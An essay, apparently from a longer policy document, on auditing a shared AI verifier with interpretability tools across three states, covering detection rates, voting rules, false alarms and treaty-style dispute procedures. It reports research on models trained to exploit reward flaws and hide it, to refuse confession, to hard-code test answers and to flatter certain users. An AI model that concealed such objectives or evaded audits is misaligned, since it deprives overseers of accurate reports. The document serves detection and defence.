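Researchers call this exercise an auditing game. In 2025 Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate the model. Three of the four found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The game shows that people can find a concealed fault, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they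 would. One failure in four is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 1% to 81% (a 95% confidence interval). Because the game had only one fault, it also cannot show whether different teams tend to miss the same faults.

People cannot repeat the test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They released 56 altered models with 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models in several ways, including two that taught a model not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had the model continue many pieces of raw text, and the continuations often resembled the model's training data. This raised the success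 rate to 58.0% without using activations.

Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. In one behaviour, which closely resembles what B suspects of the verifier, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this unaided, and none of the activation tools helped. On the models with weaker training against confession, another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16. B should therefore insist on the right to run such tests alongside its explainer.

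Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an investigator can have the right evidence and not use it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. Features recovered from its activations referred to the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator agent kept asking general questions about coding. A miss rate therefore depends on the people or agents who use the explainer and the time they have, as well as on the explainer itself. If the parties measured it with expert teams over a month, it would not apply to a real audit that a smaller team had to finish in a week.

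Natural language autoencoders have done well on a simpler task. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (September 2026) trained three copies of each of four models to hint at a word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then applied the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for the original models, without training them further. The autoencoders' explanations named the concealed word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text.

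The experiment controlled well for lucky guesses, because the three copies of a model read the same prompt, which contained none of the words. In that shared text, explanations named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. An explainer that only repeated the nearby text would have given the same answer for all three copies. The result also means the parties might not need to retrain their explainers for every test copy, at least when the alterations are light.

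Most positions nevertheless revealed nothing. In the concealed-word tests, explaining a random 5% of positions was 59% as successful as explaining them all, while explaining 5% chosen by their place in the conversation was 96% as successful. Two teams with equally good explainers could therefore disagree because they read different parts of the record, so each report should state which positions the team examined. The study covered fairly short texts, and one AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged all 4.7 million explanations, which Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

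### When planted faults are too easy to find

The same fault can be easy or hard to detect depending on how it was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless faults in small models, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They planted each fault by seven methods and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. An AI investigator that did not know the fault then interpreted the output of activation oracles and other tools, and a separate judge that did know it graded the investigator's answers.

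The oracles revealed the fault 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly. When Szablewski and colleagues trained fresh models on the outputs of the faulty ones, the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%, and for one group of fresh models it was 5.6%. This is possibly because the fresh models learned the fault from ordinary-looking answers rather than from the unnatural texts used to plant it originally. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not hold for a verifier. But if the parties planted every fault in the most convenient way, they could easily conclude that their explainers find faults more than twice as often as they really do.

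Karvonen and colleagues offer another explanation for why planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. A hidden word stands out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the text, so an auditor can look for anything that does not belong. A natural fault is usually a reaction to something in the text. For example, every record from A contains signs of its origin, so an explanation that mentions them would look normal whether or not they influenced the verdict.

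Comparing a faulty model with its unaltered original also makes the task easier. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied autoencoders to the difference between the two models' activations and recovered the concealed word for most of the models they tried. On models that had learned to behave badly from narrow training, such as training on risky financial advice, the method did worse than the best existing methods. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports finding planted objectives in all six runs, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. The researchers found them with a ranking that compared texts where the objective was active with texts where it was not, so they already knew which texts to compare. In a real audit, B has no verifier that it knows to be clean and does not know which records trigger the bias.

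The parties should therefore give the explainers only what they would have in the audit. They should plant each fault in several ways, match the versions for strength, and discard any that ordinary testing exposes. Some faults should enter during the verifier's normal training, for example through mislabelled records, because Szablewski and colleagues found that faults planted this way were often among the hardest to find. Only the supplier can repeat that training, and its staff would know which faults they had planted, so the supplier's own state could not be graded on them.

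### How many faults are enough

Suppose that the neutral team plants 40 faults, and that A's explainer misses 8, B's misses 10 and C's misses 12. If the misses were independent, the expected number that all three miss would be

40 × (8/40) × (10/40) × (12/40) = 0.6

If all three miss the same four faults, they probably share a blind spot. Its size is about as uncertain as in the earlier example with 50 known faults.

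A good result can also mislead. If *s* is the proportion of faults that all the explainers miss, a test with *k* planted faults has a (1 − *s*)ᵏ chance of revealing no shared miss.

| Planted faults | Chance of no shared miss if all three miss 10% | If all three miss 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 36% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 0.6% |

With 20 faults, the parties would have about a one in three chance of overlooking a 5% blind spot completely. A single shared miss would also be weak evidence of a blind spot. In the earlier example with 20% miss rates, all three explainers miss 10.1% of faults if half of their misses are shared, and 0.8% if their misses are independent. Exactly one shared miss in 20 faults is therefore only about twice as likely in the first case (27%) as in the second (14%).

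These calculations treat each fault as a separate trial. One bias planted in four ways counts as one fault, though it gives useful information about the planting methods. By that standard, the 56 models of Sheshadri and colleagues contain 14 faults, and the 16 investigations of each model measure how much luck affects a single attempt. The parties would do better to plant new kinds of fault than to repeat old ones.

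### Changing the state that an explainer names

Some checks do not require anyone to believe an explainer. Suppose B's explainer reports that the verifier registers a record as coming from A and becomes more lenient as a result. C's engineers can test this without B's model. They prepare pairs of records that differ only in the details identifying the country, run the verifier on both, and average the activations at one layer for each group. With *μ*_A and *μ*_B for the two averages, they run the verifier again on A's records and change each activation *h* to

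h′ = h + (μ_B − μ_A)

The rest of the record is unchanged, but the verifier's internal state now resembles its state when reading a record from B. If the explainer is right, the verdicts should become stricter. Before the run, all three states should commit to a prediction of how the verdicts will change and by roughly how much.

In an invented example, the verifier passes 60 of 100 incriminating records from A and 30 of their 100 counterparts from B. After the change, it passes only 33 of A's. Because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a network's output, the engineers repeat the test with pushes of the same length in random directions, and the verifier passes between 58 and 62. They then reverse the change on B's records, and the verifier passes 57 instead of 30. The drop from 60 to 33 indicates that the leniency depends on the state the explainer named, and the rise from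 30 to 57 indicates that adding this state is enough to produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists these two properties, necessity and sufficiency, among the basics of causal inference, and treats causal verification as a separate topic from the discovery of a mechanism.

This test has an advantage over editing the record. The verifier might infer a record's origin from dozens of small formatting habits, and an editor could not be sure of changing them all. The engineers can shift the verifier's resulting internal state without identifying those habits. To do this, they would need pairs of records that really come from the two countries, and such pairs may also differ in other ways, such as the customers' language. A changed verdict would then show only that at least one of these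 differences affected it.

The engineers should measure the altered verifier's verdicts on records rather than ask it about itself. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed their models' activations towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have. The investigating agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

If the verdicts do not change, B's explainer may have reported an influence that does not exist. But the verifier may also hold the same information at another layer, or in a form that the average difference does not capture. The engineers can repeat the test at other layers, and they can run it on a planted fault of the same kind to see whether it changes the verdicts when the influence is real.

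## Deciding what to do when the explainers disagree

Suppose the teams have opened their reports, and B's explainer reports a bias that A's and C's do not. The three states know from the planted faults how often each explainer goes wrong, but not which one is wrong this time. They must also decide whether the verifier keeps working while they find out, and this decision gives each state a reason to report falsely.

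### Why the reports might differ

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Different wording | The teams make the same predictions about the verifier's verdicts |
| A weaker explainer | It missed planted faults of the same kind |
| A poor adapter | A simple classifier can tell A's records from B's in the verifier's activations, but not after the adapter has converted them |
| A real fault that only one explainer can see | That team's predictions come true on new records |
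| A false report made for advantage | The explainer does not give the same answer when others run it again, or the team's predictions fail |

Differences in wording, skill and adapters are the easiest causes of disagreement to check, because the parties already have the materials. If B's team writes that the verifier discounts the source and C's team writes that it trusts the sender, each team can predict how the verdict will change when a record's origin changes. If their predictions match, the teams disagreed only about wording.

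B's officials might change the answer their explainer gave. The other states can expose this by running B's explainer again in the sealed facility on the same activations, using the hash B published before the audit to confirm that it is the same model. The explainer's random choices when writing text would need to be the same in both runs. Otherwise, it could give a different answer the second time even if B's officials had reported the first one accurately. The same check works on A if its officials leave out something their explainer found.

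B might instead have trained its explainer to invent a bias, in which case a second run would produce the same false report. The explainer would also raise alarms on the clean test copies, unless B had trained it to invent the bias only when a cue was present, such as the name of the customer in the disputed record. Until someone tests the verifier itself, this false report looks the same as a report of a real fault that only B can detect.

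### Three ways to count the reports

The parties could treat the verifier as faulty if any one explainer reports a fault, if two of the three do, or only if all three do. Suppose, as before, that each explainer misses 20% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound verifiers. If misses are independent, the share of faults that each rule catches is

any one: 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

two of three: 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

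all three: 0.8³ = 51.2%

The false-alarm rates, also assuming independence, are

any one: 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

two of three: 0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7%

all three: 0.05³ = 0.01%

Now suppose that half of each explainer's misses come from a shared blind spot. All three miss the same 10% of faults, and each finds 88.9% of the rest. The shares become

any one: 0.9 × (1 − 0.111³) = 89.9%

two of three: 0.9 × (0.889³ + 3 × 0.889² × 0.111) = 86.9%

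all three: 0.9 × 0.889³ = 63.2%

The blind spot makes the two looser rules worse but improves the strictest one. With 100 faults, the three explainers make 60 misses in total, with or without the blind spot. The strictest rule loses a fault if even one explainer misses it, so further misses on the same fault do no more harm. If the misses are independent, they fall on about 49 different faults, and the rule loses all of them. With the blind spot, 30 of the misses fall on the same ten faults and the other 30 fall on about 27 more, so the rule loses only about 37. The blind spot is still undesirable because those ten faults escape every rule.

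Suppose the chance of a fault was 10% before the audit and the explainers share this blind spot. An alarm then raises that chance to 41% under the loosest rule, 93% under the two-of-three rule, and 99.8% under the strictest rule.

A count of reports also omits who made them. If the three explainers are equally good and miss faults independently, B alone reports a fault in 0.8 × 0.2² = 3.2% of faulty verifiers and 0.05 × 0.95² = 4.5% of sound ones. The chance of a fault then falls from 10% to 7.3%, because the two clean reports are stronger evidence than B's report. With the shared blind spot, it falls to 2.4%, because A and C would probably also have detected any fault that B can detect.

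But B may have trained its explainer specifically to notice origin. Suppose it misses 20% of faults that involve origin, while A's and C's each miss 80%, independently. If the chance of such a fault was 10% beforehand, B's lone report raises it to

(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8²) / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95²) ≈ 56%

The same three answers can therefore mean a 2% or a 56% chance of a fault, depending on how well each explainer finds that kind of fault. This is a good reason to group the planted faults by kind and publish each explainer's results for each group.

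Research on AI judges gives some support for taking a minority's objections seriously. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had fourteen language models judge AI-written comments on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the good comments but caught fewer than 25% of the bad ones, and a majority vote caught 19.2%. When four votes were enough to reject a comment, the panel caught 30.9% of the bad comments and still accepted 95.5% of the good ones. The researchers needed human-graded answers to find that four was the best threshold. Even then the panel missed more than two-thirds of the bad comments, because no voting rule can help when hardly any judge objects.

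About 9.7% of the judges' outputs were missing or unusable. A rule that required ten votes for "valid" performed worse than the four-vote rule, partly because it counted every missing answer as a rejection. The parties would have to decide in advance how to count "cannot tell". If a finding needs all three reports, A could block it by answering "cannot tell" every time, without making a false statement.

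Related explainers also cause a problem for any count. Hossain and colleagues compared two patterns of error, one shared by most judges and one concentrated in a smaller group. When errors are concentrated this way, the average correlation across all the judges can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. For this pattern, they ranked decisions by how many supporters came from outside the group. No fixed rule they tried was best for both patterns, so they recommend using trusted examples to choose a rule beforehand. An automatic selection method they tried on eight outside datasets picked a plain majority every time, so a more elaborate rule may often be unnecessary.

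If two of the explainers are related, weighting the reports differently would not make up for the missing independent evidence. Kohli estimates that the nine judges in that study were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and argues that no weighting could yield a third independent vote.

### What each rule would tempt states to do

These error rates assume that each state reports what its explainer found. Suppose instead that A always reports no fault, or that B always reports one, while the other two states remain honest. With the same shared blind spot, the rates become

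| Rule | Faults caught if A never reports one | False alarms if B always reports one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 88.9% | 100% |
| Two of three | 71.1% | 9.8% |
| All three | 0% | 0.25% |

If one report is enough to halt the verifier, any state can halt it at any time. B could do this to embarrass A, or A could do it just before starting an influence campaign, so that nobody would read A's records until the verifier was working again. If a finding of bias needs all three reports, the state that benefits from the bias can block the finding.

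The two-of-three rule is much harder for one state to abuse. However, if A never reports a fault and B always does, C's report alone decides the result. The audit then catches 80% of faults with a 5% false-alarm rate, no better than a single explainer. A and B would both have a strong reason to pressure C's officials or to supply C's explainer. The rule also does not protect C when A and B want the same result.

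Many of these temptations arise because the same vote both raises the alarm and decides the response. The parties could instead let any single report open an investigation, but suspend or change the verifier only if the other states could reproduce the result. Under the loose rule, they would then investigate about one sound verifier in seven, and a state would gain much less strategically from a false alarm.

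### Telling cheating from malfunction

Cankaya describes a similar difficulty in data-centre monitoring, called the attribution problem. When a hash does not match, the mismatch alone does not show whether someone cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a chip, or the software mishandled an unusual case. If a cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction, the risk of detection deters less, but treating every malfunction as cheating would destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of escalating over ambiguous technical signs.

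In the draft, the response to a failure depends on how ambiguous the failure is. A state that cannot produce a record matching its hash fails the check outright. If inspectors rerun a recorded computation and get a different output, the state may have described the computation falsely or the equipment may be at fault, so they investigate. They also investigate when the three computer clusters disagree. Cankaya wants a procedure, agreed in advance, that discloses more at each step and reliably ends by attributing the problem to technical error or malice. But the draft does not cover what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question. It instead includes a question for readers about how to design one that would satisfy both sides.

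Several readers objected in the comments on the online version. One doubted that AI inspectors could support the deterrence argument, because they would raise so many false alarms that a cheating state could persuade others to disregard the real ones. Another said a cheating state could succeed without avoiding the samples, by staying within the range of ordinary false alarms until inspectors learned to dismiss them. This commenter added that the false-alarm rate comes from the detector, so it limits what any investigation can attribute, whoever runs it. Cankaya had not yet answered the first objection when the second commenter raised it again.

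The same thing could happen with explainers. Suppose the supplier updates the verifier every month and the parties audit each version. If a report from any one explainer counts as an alarm, three honest explainers would have an 84% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year, even if every version was sound. After a few false alarms, governments might act on only one alarm in ten. A rule that catches 89.9% of faults would then lead to action on only 9% of them. That would no longer deter a state that stood to lose five times what it could gain by planting a bias, because deterring it would take at least a 20% chance of action.

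Cankaya did reply to a commenter's related objection that getting identical results from a second run would require controlling every part of the software, at great expense. Cankaya answered that identical results under fixed conditions are already normal in inference, and had confirmed this by repeating runs on different hardware. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training. An audit of the verifier needs only the claim about inference. If the verifier's activations varied from run to run, A could blame the hardware for any difference between the explainers.

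Repeating tests also partly solves the problem of false alarms. Unlike a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, a bias in a frozen verifier persists from one run to the next, and the parties can test for it on as many new records as they like. This lets them distinguish a real fault from an explainer's mistake much more reliably than they could from a single mismatch in a data centre. Repeating the test does not reveal whether someone caused the fault on purpose.

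One reader of the draft also pointed out that the whole design fails if states can build data centres undetected. Cankaya agreed, and called this an important problem whose solutions are more political than technical. Another reader noted that the draft considers only human adversaries, whereas deterrence may not work on an AI that does not care what happens after it is caught. If the verifier had aims of its own, penalties agreed between A and B would not restrain it, and the parties would have to rely on finding the fault.

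### Rules for raising and answering an alarm

The most useful remedy is to require a state that raises an alarm to back it with a sealed prediction about edited records, which the others can test on their own clusters. This makes an invented fault hard to sustain, but it also forces B to reveal what it suspects. The supplier might then fix only the cases B had shown, so the parties should test any repair on new records. B could also be right about a fault and still be unable to find the conditions that trigger it.

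A neutral explainer could help in such cases if nobody had seen its output before the dispute. In the earlier example, B's lone report puts the chance of a fault at 56%. Suppose a neutral explainer misses 20% of origin faults and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others. A second report of bias then raises the chance to 95%, and a clean report lowers it to 21%. If the neutral explainer instead misses 80% of origin faults, as A's and C's do, a clean report lowers the chance only to 51%. The parties should therefore choose a neutral explainer for its record on the kind of fault in dispute as well as its neutrality.

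The parties could also limit how many unproven alarms each may raise. Cankaya proposes an agreed allowance for technical faults, with each side treating a higher rate as suspicious, because a party can trigger a fault deliberately to leak a bit of information. In twenty audits, an honest explainer with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise one false alarm on average and more than three only 1.6% of the time, so a limit of three would seldom punish an honest party. But B could save its three alarms for politically useful moments. If A supplied the verifier, it could build in harmless oddities that look like bias to make B use up its allowance.

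Two existing treaties penalize states for abusing inspection requests but not for honest mistakes. Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the preparations, and may lose the right to request inspections or sit on the treaty's Executive Council for a time. Under the chemical weapons treaty's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, that treaty's Executive Council considers whether a state that abused the process should bear some of the cost. An AI agreement could likewise impose penalties only when a state had altered its explainer's answer or trained the explainer to report faults that don't exist.

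The two treaties differ in what happens if the Council cannot agree. A nuclear inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour, so the accuser has to win support. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote within twelve hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. In an audit, the chemical rule is better for opening an investigation, which only means running more tests on a machine. The nuclear rule is better for deciding whether to suspend the verifier. Neither treaty lets the accuser or the accused vote on whether the inspection takes place. If A, B and C copied that rule, C alone would decide every dispute between A and B, so they would need more members or an outside panel.

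Staged disclosure would limit what an accuser could learn from a false alarm. The test-ban treaty encourages states to first ask a suspected state for an explanation, which it must give within 48 hours. Inspectors start with the least intrusive methods wherever possible, and need a separate vote before drilling. In an audit, the parties could begin with the fixed answers, then run the accuser's test, then let inspectors read the full explanations inside the facility. They would open the verifier's training data only if the dispute continued.

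The verifier could keep working during the dispute, with its verdicts on the affected records marked as provisional, and inspectors could re-examine the stored records later with better software. A party would then gain much less from raising a false alarm to halt the verifier. Delay would still be a problem, because a campaign could achieve its purpose before anyone re-examined the records, and Cankaya notes that deterrence requires timely consequences.

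### One dispute from beginning to end

In this invented case, B's explainer reports that the verifier discounts evidence against A, but A's and C's explainers report no such bias. Under the agreement, one report is enough to open an investigation. B's report does not yet count as proven, and the verifier stays in use.

The other states first run B's explainer again on the saved activations and get the same answer, so B's officials did not alter the answer. They then look at the faults planted by the neutral team, ten of which involved a record's origin. B's explainer found eight of the ten, and A's and C's found two each. Each explainer raised false alarms on 5% of the clean copies. The earlier calculation used these rates and put the chance of a fault at 56%. That figure is rough, because eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. It justifies further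 tests, but not a finding against the verifier.

C's engineers next examine their adapter. A simple classifier can distinguish A's records from B's with 98% accuracy using the verifier's own activations, but with only 53% accuracy, close to guessing, after the adapter has converted them. C therefore changes its answer from "no" to "cannot tell". The estimated chance of a fault rises only to 60%, because C's explainer seldom found such faults anyway.

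B now has to produce a test. Its team takes 200 incriminating records from A, replaces the names and addresses with ones from B, and predicts that the verifier's pass rate will fall by at least 20 percentage points. The verifier passes 90 of the originals and 86 of the edited versions, a difference of two percentage points. A's officials call the alarm false and ask to close the case.

The rules allow B two more predictions, each on new records. B's team rereads its explainer's output and notices that most of the remarks about origin come from records containing a code for the scheduling software in A's data centres. The first edit had left this code in place. The team predicts that removing it will make the verifier stricter. On 100 new records, the verifier passes 61 with the code and 29 without it. If the code had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than once in 100,000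 tries, so B's second attempt was not just lucky.

A and C repeat the test on their own clusters and get the same verdicts, so the finding no longer depends on B's explainer. The parties do not need to intervene on the verifier's activations to show that the code affects the verdict, though doing so could add evidence about how it does.

The parties still have to ask how the fault got there. Inspectors find 2,000 training examples containing the code, of which 1,950 are harmless advertisements. The verifier probably learned to treat the code as a sign that a record is harmless. The supplier may not have noticed this, or may have chosen the examples for that purpose. The supplier's staff deny doing it deliberately, and inspectors can't tell from the verifier whether that is true. The investigation therefore can't decide between error and malice, as Cankaya wants it to. The agreement should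 allow a third outcome, in which the parties treat the fault as proven and its cause as unknown, so that they can repair the verifier without first agreeing on whom to blame.

The supplier retrains the verifier on a more balanced set of examples, and the parties repeat the tests with new records and new planted faults. They then use the repaired verifier to read every stored record from A that contains the code. It marks the disputed advertising record as a violation. People from all three states review the posts before deciding whether A broke the ban on covert influence campaigns. B's alarm counts as proven and does not reduce B's allowance.

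If B's second and third predictions had failed too, the alarm would have counted as unproven and the verifier would have stayed in use. B could still have judged the matter for itself, as states may under the test-ban treaty. It could also have reopened the case if a better explainer later produced a test that worked on the stored records.
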